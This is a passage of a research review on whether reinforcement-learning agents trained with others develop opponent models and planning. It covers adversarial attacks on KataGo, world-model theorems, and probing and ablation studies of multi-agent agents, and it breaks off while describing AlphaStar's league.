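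A better opponent model might not have prevented KataGo's defeats, either. Its network misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe, so even if it knew exactly whom it was facing, it could still fall for the attack unless it searched far enough to see the capture. I think most of the failure came from narrow experience, since rings like these seldom come up in self-play.

Several attempts to repair the blind spot support that reading. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The resulting networks beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses:

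- **More practice positions.** By May 2024, KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, including some from newer attacks. A new adversary still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another, trained against the December 2023 network, won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, using under 5% of the defender's computing power, though only 4% at 4,096.
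- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The arms race is the most relevant of these to the social view because it is a small autocurriculum. KataGo learned from each new attack, but mostly how to beat that particular attack. To a human, the variants of the ring look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal has little reason to explore odd positions. They suggest that training against a population of strategies might work better.

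People can use the ring too. One of Wang's coauthors, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the leading South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone head start against KataGo in July 2026, lost the first game badly and won the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, seemingly stupid moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This was only a remark, but it suggests that the weakness remains after four years of repairs.

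### What happens when designers add an opponent model

Several studies from 2026 added an opponent model by hand and found that it helped, sometimes a lot. It should have helped very little if training on reward had already produced a good one, so skeptics can take this result as a sign that ordinary training had not.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave their agent four small networks with memory. One learned to predict the opponents' next actions, one what the opponents could see, one the future state of the game, and one the agent's own future reward. Another component learned how much weight to give each network. The agent outperformed a version without these components in Kuhn poker, a predator-prey game, a food-gathering game and a football scenario, and its lead tended to grow as the opponents became more diverse.

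The comparison is less damning than it looks because the plain agent had no memory. In Kuhn poker, an agent that forgets every earlier hand cannot work out how its opponent plays, however long it trains. A test of an agent with a single memory network trained on all four predictions partly addressed this. That agent beat the plain agent in predator-prey when the prey could see only nearby predators, but not when the prey could see them all. The full design beat the plain agent in both versions, so memory alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, none of these comparisons included an agent that had memory and learned from reward alone, which is the agent whose opponent model is in question.

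Some of the gain may also have little to do with modeling opponents. In predator-prey and food-gathering, predicting the agent's own future reward was more useful than any other single prediction, and predicting the opponents' actions generally did poorly. In football, all six opponents followed the same built-in program, so the agent had no differences between them to discover. The module could still help there by anticipating the defenders' movements, or by giving the network more to learn from.

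Ni and colleagues offer better support for the skeptics, because their plain agent trained with a varied population. In their task, Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup together. The plain agent trained with all ten partners in a pool. The alternative system combined a set of specialists, each trained with a group of similar partners, with networks that inferred a new partner's intentions and picked a specialist to match. With unfamiliar partners, this system matched or beat the plain agent in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. On the hardest layout, its lead grew as the pool expanded from 5 partners to 75.

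The proposed explanation is that training easily finds one policy that works tolerably well with every partner, while adapting to each partner takes several strategies and a long memory. This directly challenges the hope that variety among partners is enough to produce opponent models. The inference could be simple, though, since predicting a partner's next button press worked nearly as well as predicting which of 44 intentions the partner had.

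One objection to all of these studies is that a module may speed up or stabilize learning without providing anything the agent needs during play. KataGo's network, for example, has an output that predicts the opponent's next move. The program never uses it to choose moves, but learning to make the prediction makes training more efficient.

Petran and Edelkamp's blanking test showed that their module could steady training, help during play, or do both, depending on the setting. On the sparse map, in thick fog and with a learning rule that trained reliably, their agent collected 0.64 more pieces of food per game than the plain agent, and blanking the heatmap turned that lead into a deficit of 0.47. With a less stable learning rule and thin fog, the lead was 1.50, and blanking reduced it to 0.84. Each setting had only three training runs, and the agent had never seen a blank heatmap, so some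 of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

In another test, both agents were given a map of where the food and the opponent probably were, updated at each sighting. The map cut the opponent model's lead from 0.96 pieces of food to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. A record of what the agent has seen can therefore replace a prediction of where the opponent is going, as long as the agent sees the opponent often enough.

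These gains also challenge the skeptics, because an added opponent model improved play on the sparse map in thick fog even after training was over, so reactive rules were not enough there. Although the results count against the claim that training reliably produces opponent models, they support the claim that agents would benefit from having them.

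## The view that varied tasks, social or not, are what produce planning

In Qi and Vul's tournaments, the same strategies competed each time, but an opponent model helped more as the games became more varied. Supporters of a third view think variety is the main cause of planning in general. They expect an agent to learn to plan when it meets too many situations to store a good response to each, and when success depends on more than the next step. Other agents can create these conditions, but so can mazes, puzzles or a long list of goals.

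### Why search can be cheaper than stored responses

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compared two ways of finding good actions. Training can tune the network's responses in advance, or the trained network can search for an action when it meets a situation. They measured both the tuning and the search in bits, each of which halves the number of options left. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy simple enough to store, so search would add nothing. But if an environment contains N situations that each call for a completely different policy, training has to divide its tuning among all of them, whereas a search deals only with the current one.

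Let B be the total number of bits that training can supply, x the bits of search that the trained network performs in each situation, and f(x) the cost of building a network that can do that much. Each situation then gets

(B − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favor the x that makes this sum largest. To see how the formula behaves, suppose that B = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
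|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search is barely worth having with two situations, but with 200, training does best to put all its effort into building the search. The formula is the same whether the situations come from opponents or from mazes, but the result depends on their having nothing in common. If one tuned response works in many situations, stored responses take much less training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

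Their second argument concerns the size of the network and doesn't need many tasks. Training tends to favor simple solutions. Listing every turn in one long, complicated maze takes more space than a general procedure for finding a path, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a maze solver from a single maze. A size limit therefore favors search, provided the network is still large enough to hold a search procedure. Memory should also help, because it lets a search carry partial results from one step to the next. A limit on running time has the opposite effect, since it favors answers worked out during training. Training may also fail to find a search procedure at all, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be no use.

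Hubinger and colleagues offered these arguments without experiments. Their main examples of tasks that reward search include chess and Go, which supporters of the social view could equally cite. They thought search helps in these games because positions branch into a huge number of possibilities, and that a network playing chess well without hand-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like it. KataGo's network plays Go well without hand-coded search, but this supports the prediction only if the network does some kind of search internally.

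### What a general agent has to know

A search is limited by how accurately the agent can predict where each option leads. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must encode such predictions, even if its designers gave it no model of the environment.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability p that never changes. The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and chooses its actions without randomizing.

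The simplest goal requires the agent to reach an acceptable state or take an acceptable action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals, to be achieved in order, has depth n. A composite goal offers a choice of sequences, and its depth is the depth of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

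The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

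|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with p = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the bound is √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, would guarantee the same precision at depth 901. Long goals require accurate predictions even from an agent that usually fails at them. For a rare event with p = 0.01, however, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.015, more than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

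In the proof, the experimenter estimates p by offering the agent bets. The experimenter sets a goal of depth 101, which requires the agent to return to state s and take action a 50 times. If the agent's first action is a, it succeeds by then reaching s′ at most k times in the 50 attempts. If its first action is some other action b, it succeeds by reaching s′ more than k times. The first action therefore shows which outcome the agent is betting on.

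Suppose p = 0.3, so the median number of successes in 50 attempts is 15. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is below 15 and on "at most k" from k = 15 onward. The experimenter subtracts a half from this switching point and divides by the number of attempts, estimating p as 14.5/50 = 0.29. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two bets are nearly equally good. With δ = 0.2, for instance, it could switch at 14.

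Goals of depth one (n = 1) are an exception. The formula puts no limit on the error for them, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better for agents that are optimal only at goals they must reach on the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so no one could infer the probabilities from its choices. Likewise, against an opponent who plays rock 75% of the time and otherwise scissors, paper is the best move, and it would still be the best move at 95%.

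The researchers also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the estimates at depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The error fell even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition. But these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether model-free agents acquire one.

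Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain away theories that trace such abilities to social complexity, including Dunbar's, because it involves only simple navigation by a single agent. Their proof does not establish this. It shows that every sufficiently general agent must have a certain feature, but not what would cause an animal or a network to become that general, so social life could still be the cause.

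### Randomness, hidden states and patchy knowledge

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning randomize, and many see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomizing agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would provide no information about the environment. In the example with p = 0.5, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

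A limitation of the extension to hidden states is that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After placing its bet, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, provided it knew which outcome was more likely when it bet. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

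Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reached a more natural result for hidden states by asking what an agent must remember. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite predictions, each with high confidence. An agent that does well on average at a set of prediction tasks that tests this difference must keep the two histories apart in its memory. The agent only has to remember differences that its tasks test, so the result is close to a mathematical version of the variety view.

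The requirement to do well at every goal is also unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers suboptimal agents that don't randomize and that choose actions using only the current state and goal. For any δ below 1, each of these agents breaks the bound on some sufficiently deep goal, so the paper derives guarantees for individual transitions, using goals that each test only one transition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves the related result that agents that carry out a range of language instructions must have partial models of the world. Real agents probably know the parts of their environment that their tasks depend on and can be badly wrong about the rest.

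### Treating an opponent as part of the environment

These results concern a single agent in an environment, so applying them to opponents takes a further inference. Suppose the opponent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state. Its replies then have fixed probabilities and become part of the environment's transitions, as in the formula for T₁ in the first section. In chess, the opponent's reply determines the next position in which the agent has to move. The probability that a move leads to a particular next position is therefore the probability that the opponent makes the reply that produces it. A sufficiently general agent would have to encode how this opponent replies to each of its possible moves, at least for the more common replies. That is exactly the information it would need to look ahead through those replies. (New games would have to start as old ones ended, because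 the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other.)

"Sufficiently general" is a demanding condition. The agent must be able to pursue goals like steering the game through a given series of positions, or making the opponent castle at most 15 times in 50 visits to the same position. KataGo has essentially one goal, to win, so the theorem implies nothing about it. That would still be true if KataGo trained against more opponents, because it would face new situations with the same goal.

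If an agent's opponent changes from game to game and it isn't told which one it faces, it has to work that out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies a similar problem. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) trained agents to walk down a corridor to a fork and then turn up or down toward a named goal. In some episodes the controls for up and down were swapped, and the agent could find this out only by trying them. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, below the 50% it would get by picking a direction at random and sticking to it. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and one that was told about the controls always succeeded. Probes on the agents with memory could not identify which controls were in force when the agent first reached the fork, but were at least 97% accurate after it had tried one direction and come back.

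Yamin and colleagues also proved that this kind of memory is necessary when two hidden conditions call for different actions in the same state. If an agent chooses correctly 90% of the time under each condition, an observer could infer the condition from its choice with 90% accuracy. The choice depends only on the goal and the agent's memory, so the memory must contain information about the condition. The same argument applies if the hidden conditions are two fixed opponents instead of two sets of controls.

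The proof applies only if an agent can find out which opponent it faces without losing much. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with three equally likely opponents, the best policy averages about 29.7 points, while a player told the opponent's type would average about 30.7, so an agent loses about one point by having to find out. When the loss is much larger, no agent can do nearly as well as one that was told, and the proof no longer applies.

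If the opponent is learning, the transition probabilities change and the theorem's assumptions fail. Counting the opponent's weights as part of the state might restore the assumptions, because its learning rule may be fixed. But the agent usually can't see those weights, and a learner may never return to earlier weights, which would make some states unreachable. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in practice. An ordinary world model treats changes caused by partners as noise, so the paper pairs it with a separate model of the other agents. None of the theorems here shows that a network would learn this separation by itself.

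### Why encoded predictions are not yet planning

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, with 50 attempts and p = 0.3, their proof has 51 possible bets, one for each k from 0 to 50. An agent could pass the test by looking up its answers in a table that lists "more than k" for every k up to 14 and "at most k" from 15 on. Anyone could read the estimate of 0.29 off that table, but the agent would not be predicting or evaluating anything.

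The obvious objection is that a truly general agent would need an impossibly large table. Even a world with two states and two actions has four state-action pairs, which can form 16 target sets. There are 256 ways to put two of these in order, and 2²⁵⁶ ways to combine those sequences into composite goals, although many of these are equivalent. No network could store a separate response to each, but a model plus a search would take far less space, as the compression argument holds. The theorem and the compression argument together make a better case for planning than either does alone. But the proof uses only a small family of goals, and a network trained only on those could still get by with stored answers.

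Under the theorem, an agent that acts well enough across many goals must encode predictions, but an agent can have predictions without acting on them. Petran and Edelkamp's forager, for example, learned to ignore its heatmap. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, similarly distinguishes predicting another agent from acting well on the prediction.

Accurate predictions also don't show that the agent represents its opponent as an agent. A forager might encode that the food on the left will probably disappear if it goes right, without distinguishing a hungry rival from food that rots. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities generally don't reveal which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. The forager could therefore have every probability right without encoding that the rival's arrival makes the food disappear. One test would be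 to give the rival a new preference and let the forager see the rival act on it in a few places. A forager with a separate opponent model could then revise its predictions everywhere, while one that had learned only the combined transitions would have to relearn them place by place.

### Where the variety comes from

Supporters of the social view can accept most of this and still argue that a designed set of puzzles eventually runs out, whereas an autocurriculum can supply new problems for as long as the opponents keep learning.

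A program can generate mazes or goals without end, but most randomly generated goals would be trivial, too hard or too similar to earlier ones, so something has to select the useful ones. An opponent does this automatically whenever it exploits a weakness in the learner. But the problems opponents pose can be narrow, as in KataGo's arms race.

Other agents may also encourage planning in a way that mazes cannot. Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting people may favor learned search, because people often search for good actions themselves. A network that learned to reproduce that search in order to predict them could reuse it to choose its own actions. The same reasoning should apply to any opponent that plans. It is less useful for explaining how planning could begin in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the learner. Unless designers have built in a search, neither copy plans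 at the start of training, so predicting the other doesn't require search.

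## Do trained agents hold information about what others will do?

The arguments for all three views concern what a network should learn from training on reward. In 2018 researchers began to study what networks actually learn when agents train together. Most used probes, so their results mainly test the weakest claim about opponent models, that information about another agent can be decoded from the network. A few later studies also removed parts of a network to see whether behavior changed.

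### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, the study closest to this question, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The agents share a reward that rises as they get closer to the landmarks and falls when they collide, so they do best by taking one landmark each, but nobody tells them which one to take.

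At each step, an agent receives 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units. The network has no memory, so the agent can't tell which way the others are moving.

After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. For each step, they fitted a linear probe to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of the episode, then tested it on held-out episodes. A probe on the first hidden layer was right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the raw observation and the second hidden layer did worse, and a probe on the network's output did no better than chance. The first-layer probe beat chance even at the first step and improved as the episode went on.

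The hidden layer gets all its information from the observation, so the network must have put the same facts into a more usable form. Where an agent ends up probably depends on its distance from each landmark, which a linear probe can't calculate from raw coordinates. The network seems to have done part of that calculation. The researchers suggest that the second layer is geared more towards choosing an action and loses some of the information about the other agents.

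Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. An untrained layer of 128 units can also make distances easier to decode by mixing its inputs, and Matiisen and colleagues did not report probing one. The probe could also work by elimination. An agent's own target was generally easier to decode than anyone else's, and a probe that decodes it can rule out that landmark for the others. If the agents always split the landmarks between them, elimination alone would raise accuracy from 33% to 50%, but not to 70%, so the higher scores require some further information about the other agents.

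### Habits that fail with strangers

The probe results come from agents trained with a modified procedure, because agents trained in the standard way were too predictable. Each standard agent had come to favor one landmark. In episodes where the team covered all three landmarks, agent 1 took landmark 1 and agent 2 took landmark 2 about three quarters of the time, and agent 3 took landmark 3 99% of the time. A probe could predict agent 3's choice almost perfectly by always answering "landmark 3".

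Matiisen and colleagues then paired each of these agents with two strangers that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. In one typical training run, the three agents covered all the landmarks this often:

| Landmark left free | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

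The original team succeeded in 48% of its episodes. Each agent did better than that among strangers when its favorite landmark was free. But when only landmark 2 was left, agent 3 almost never took it, although its input showed the positions of the landmark and both strangers. In this simple form of co-adaptation, an agent that always heads for landmark 3 doesn't need to predict its partners once they have learned to avoid that landmark.

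The researchers tried three remedies. Shuffling the order of the agents at the start of each episode worked best. An agent's input lists its partners in order, so if the order is fixed, the network can learn to rely on the partner at a given position in the list behaving in a given way. Shuffling prevents this, so the network has to respond to where its partners are. Agents trained this way did about as well with strangers as with one another. Using a single network for all three agents also helped with strangers, but it made the agents much worse at working together.

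The third remedy was an ensemble, which trains several networks for each place in the order so that every agent trains with a wider range of partners. It improved play among the trained agents but not with unfamiliar partners. Matiisen and colleagues did not test why, but a plausible reason is that the order stayed fixed, so all the networks trained for third place could still settle on landmark 3. An agent would then train with many partners that differed in detail but divided up the landmarks in the same way.

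The 50 to 70% accuracy comes from the shuffled agents and the 2% success rate from the standard ones, so the study doesn't show that agents could tell where their partners were going but failed to act on it. The evidence that agents held information about others is stronger for the shuffled agents, which also coped with strangers. Nobody tested whether they coped because of that information.

A later UCLA dissertation, *Learning to work with others*, tackled the problem by giving agents two attention heads, components that each select part of the input to focus on. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, although nobody had assigned them those roles. These agents generalized to new social situations significantly better than agents with one head.

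More variety in training does not remove such habits entirely. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 Capture the Flag agents for about 450,000 games, with changing teammates, changing opponents and randomly generated maps. They asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of the agents. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When every game used a new random map, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

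So the agents kept to their routes while two people exploited them. This was partly because their weights were fixed, and if their memory was reset before each five-minute game, they could not learn from one game to the next. They still had time within a game to respond to opponents who were avoiding them, but they did not respond well enough to stop losing. The random maps protected the agents because the testers could no longer learn the routes in advance, so the 25% figure is not evidence that the agents had worked out what the testers were doing.

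### The present state of the game and its future

Jaderberg and colleagues also used linear probes to find out what one of their agents encoded about the game. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate, and applied each to five points in time, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 features. They fitted the probes using 4.5 million moments of play and compared the results with those from a self-play agent and an untrained network.

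Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random moment when the feature is true above a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. For the feature "both flags are away from their bases and nobody is carrying them", the probe scored 91% on the population-trained agent and 70% on the self-play agent, though neither agent had been trained to identify any of the probed features.

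In an agent trained to play capture the flag, one unit in the network was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread across many units after 45,000 games, and a single unit carried it by about 200,000 games. Who holds the flag is a fact about the present rather than about the teammate's goals, beliefs or next actions, but it would help predict the teammate's behavior, since a flag carrier usually heads home. The information may come partly from the game's display, which shows the status of the flags. A similar unit, for an opponent holding the flag, responded at some moments to the carrier and at others to the on-screen information.

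The probes looked only 20 frames ahead, which is at most 1.3 seconds because the agent acts 15 times a second. The agent encoded the past particularly well. The researchers also did not silence the teammate unit to see what changed. They could have tested whether this stopped the agent from following teammates who carried the flag, a habit that was common midway through training and later mostly disappeared.

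OpenAI Five, a program that plays the strategy game Dota 2, provides evidence about longer periods. Five recurrent networks, trained by self-play, each control one character on a team. Games last about 40 minutes, but the training algorithm traced the effects of each network's memory back through only 2.1 seconds of play at a time. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders to predict future events from that memory, including which enemy buildings a character would attack and when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings.

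A decoder's target value says how soon an event will happen. Let x_t be 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The target is

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t), with γ = 1 − 1/900

The target is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step further back. At about 7.5 steps per second, the target a minute before the event is about 0.6. Training data came in 34-second slices, so many events fell outside the slice. In those cases, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the missing future data.

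Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one match against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was ready to carry it out. In another, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, and the prediction disappeared when an enemy character came to defend the tower.

The researchers also compared decoders trained on networks from different stages of training, using 1,000 self-play games. Prediction of the team's own objectives peaked at version 10,000 of the network, while prediction of enemy objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. In the Capture the Flag agent, information about its own base also appeared before information about its teammate's situation. Perhaps information about others helps an agent only once it has learned the basics. However, the enemy in self-play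 is a copy of the agent, so it may have become easier to predict because it played better and more consistently.

These results are weaker evidence about the network than the landmark results, even though the predictions reach much further. The decoders were small networks with hidden layers, not linear probes, so they could have computed much of the prediction themselves. For example, the agent's memory might encode that a tower is badly damaged and that five attackers are nearby, which any competent player has to track. A non-linear decoder could learn from this that the tower will soon fall, even if the agent had not predicted it. Raiman and colleagues did not report a decoder trained on the raw observation, which would have shown how much the agent's network added.

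The Dota 2 researchers also made no interventions. Bush and colleagues later edited the internal plan of an agent that solves puzzles alone. The equivalent in Dota 2 would be to change the memory so that the decoder predicts an enemy attack on a different tower, then see whether the team moves to defend it. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the decoders only pick up signs that an attack is under way. Planning also requires comparing alternatives, and the decoders don't show that the agent compared that attack with any other possibility.

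### What another agent can see

An agent might also hold information about what another agent can see, which limits what the other agent can know. Labash, Aru and colleagues in the Tartu group tested this in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), using a grid world based on experiments with chimpanzees in which a low-ranking animal took more of the food that a dominant one couldn't see. Their agent gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of vision and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it. The best agent took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't have taken it.

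The researchers trained four types of agent, which differed in whether vision and movement were relative to the agent's own body or to a fixed map. Only the type with both relative to its own body did well. Yet in three of the four types, a linear probe could reliably detect whether the dominant agent saw the food. At least two types therefore encoded this deciding fact but still performed poorly, which shows more clearly than anything in the landmark study that an agent can hold information without using it successfully. These agents probably struggled to turn the fact into movement, since networks that only had to report it had learned it more easily with a map-based view.

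Labash and colleagues call the skill only "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed long training on one task, while chimpanzees and children solve such tasks without any. Even the word "perspective" may overstate the skill. The agent had to combine the food's position with the dominant agent's position and orientation. Because the environment imposed the penalty automatically, a motionless object facing the food would have posed the same problem, and the agent did not need to predict any behavior.

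### Why a trained predictor is not evidence of emergence

The observer in *Machine Theory of Mind*, the best-known network for modeling other agents, has little bearing on whether opponent models emerge, because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it specifically to predict what other agents would do. It also saw all of each grid, and each agent it watched was alone in its grid, so those agents had no one to model.

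The network's success does show how much a record of behavior can reveal. In one experiment, each agent chose at random among five actions, with its own fixed probabilities. Agents in one group nearly always repeated a single favorite action. After one observed move, the ideal estimate of the chance that such an agent will repeat it is (1 + 0.01)/(1 + 5 × 0.01), or about 96%. In a group whose agents chose more evenly among the actions, it is (1 + 3)/(1 + 5 × 3), or 25%, barely above the 20% expected with no observation. The network learned to approximate the ideal estimates for whichever group it trained on.

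A network can therefore learn both how a population behaves and how much weight to give a single observation. An agent trained on reward might learn the same things if they helped it get more reward, but researchers have to examine such an agent to find out. The observer is less like that agent than like a very large probe applied to behavior instead of activations.

### From reading to removing

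The clearest later evidence that such information can emerge comes from the cooking game Overcooked. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with memory alongside partners that were fast or slow at two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, so knowing the partner's strengths was useful. It received no labels for those strengths and had no separate component for modeling partners.

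Linear probes on the agent's memory could not recover a partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the episode went on, even for combinations of speeds that the agent had not seen in training. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. The probes did much worse on agents trained without the ability to assign jobs, which suggests that an agent keeps such information mainly when it can use it.

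However, an agent trained with only one partner also encoded the speeds of new partners, and did so better than agents that had met many partners but could not assign jobs. Its training had never rewarded it for telling partners apart. A partner's pace affects what happens in the kitchen, so any memory of recent events will contain traces of it. Some of what the probes found in the main agent is probably this incidental information. Mon-Williams and colleagues left to future work interventions such as transplanting the memory from one episode into another.

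In a January 2026 paper, Jiang, Gu and colleagues at UCLA intervened on units that had become linked to a partner during training. For *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, they trained pairs of agents on a task they had also given to mice. The two agents were separated by a barrier, and each had to reach a target and "poke" it within two steps of the other. The targets moved between trials, so the agents could not succeed just by timing their own movements. They learned to wait for a partner that was still far away.

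In the agents' recurrent networks, the researchers found "hold" units, which were more active when an agent was near its target and its partner was far from its own, and "proceed" units, which were more active when both were near. They then removed units of each type:

| Units removed | Correct trials | Total pokes | Mistimed pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fell sharply | Little change | Rose |
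| Proceed | Fell sharply | Fell by 73% | No rise |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough to account for as much of the network's activity as the targeted units did. Agents poked too early without hold units and mostly didn't poke without proceed units. These failures are more informative than the drop in performance because each matches what the removed units seemed to do, which would be unlikely if the damage had only disrupted the network generally.

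This is good evidence that cooperation depended on these units, but weaker evidence that the units represent the partner. They combine the partner's position with the agent's own, so they might be closer to commands to wait or go, and deleting a command to wait would also cause early pokes. An agent can also see where its partner is, so the network only has to encode the partner's present position, not predict its next move. Jiang and colleagues could separate these possibilities by editing the activations instead of deleting units. If they made the network represent a nearby partner as distant, leaving the agent's own position unchanged, the agent should wait.

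The same laboratory had reported a broader intervention in *Nature* in 2025. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the researchers identified patterns of activity shared by two interacting agents, and disrupting these patterns substantially reduced social behavior. They attribute the patterns to each agent representing the other's actions. The result shows that the shared activity contributes to social behavior, but not that it contains a prediction of what the other agent will do.

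Some other interventions involve information that designers built into the agents or trained them to represent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents whose decisions pass through a layer of named concepts, some of them about teammates. Overwriting those concepts tests whether the agents are coordinating, since the team's reward should fall if they are, but the designers built the concepts in. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) reports a "social neuron" that encodes whether an expert is present for the agent to follow. The designers had trained the network to reconstruct other players' positions, and the analysis measured how interventions affected the accuracy of a probe, not the agent's behavior. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) changes activations in football-playing agents to alter how they play, but does not identify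 an opponent model.

Outside chess, no published study appears to have edited an emergent prediction of another agent's next action or goal and shown that behavior changes to match. The landmark task would be an easy place to try this. An experimenter could change the first hidden layer of a shuffled agent so that a partner headed for landmark 1 appears to be headed for landmark 2. If the agent uses that information, it should switch from landmark 2 to landmark 1.

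## Do agents work out whom they are playing with as play goes on?

Most of what researchers have found inside trained networks concerns where other agents are or what they are about to do. Inferring what kind of player a stranger is takes longer, because the evidence builds up only during play. Training with varied partners encourages an agent to learn this in-context inference, but the agent may instead learn one strategy that works against all of them.

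### How AlphaStar's league chose opponents

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained for 44 days in a league of 12 learning agents. StarCraft II players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 agents started as copies of a network trained to imitate human games. The training program periodically froze a copy of a learning agent and kept it as a permanent opponent. Training created almost 900 players in total.

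An agent's role determined which opponents it met:

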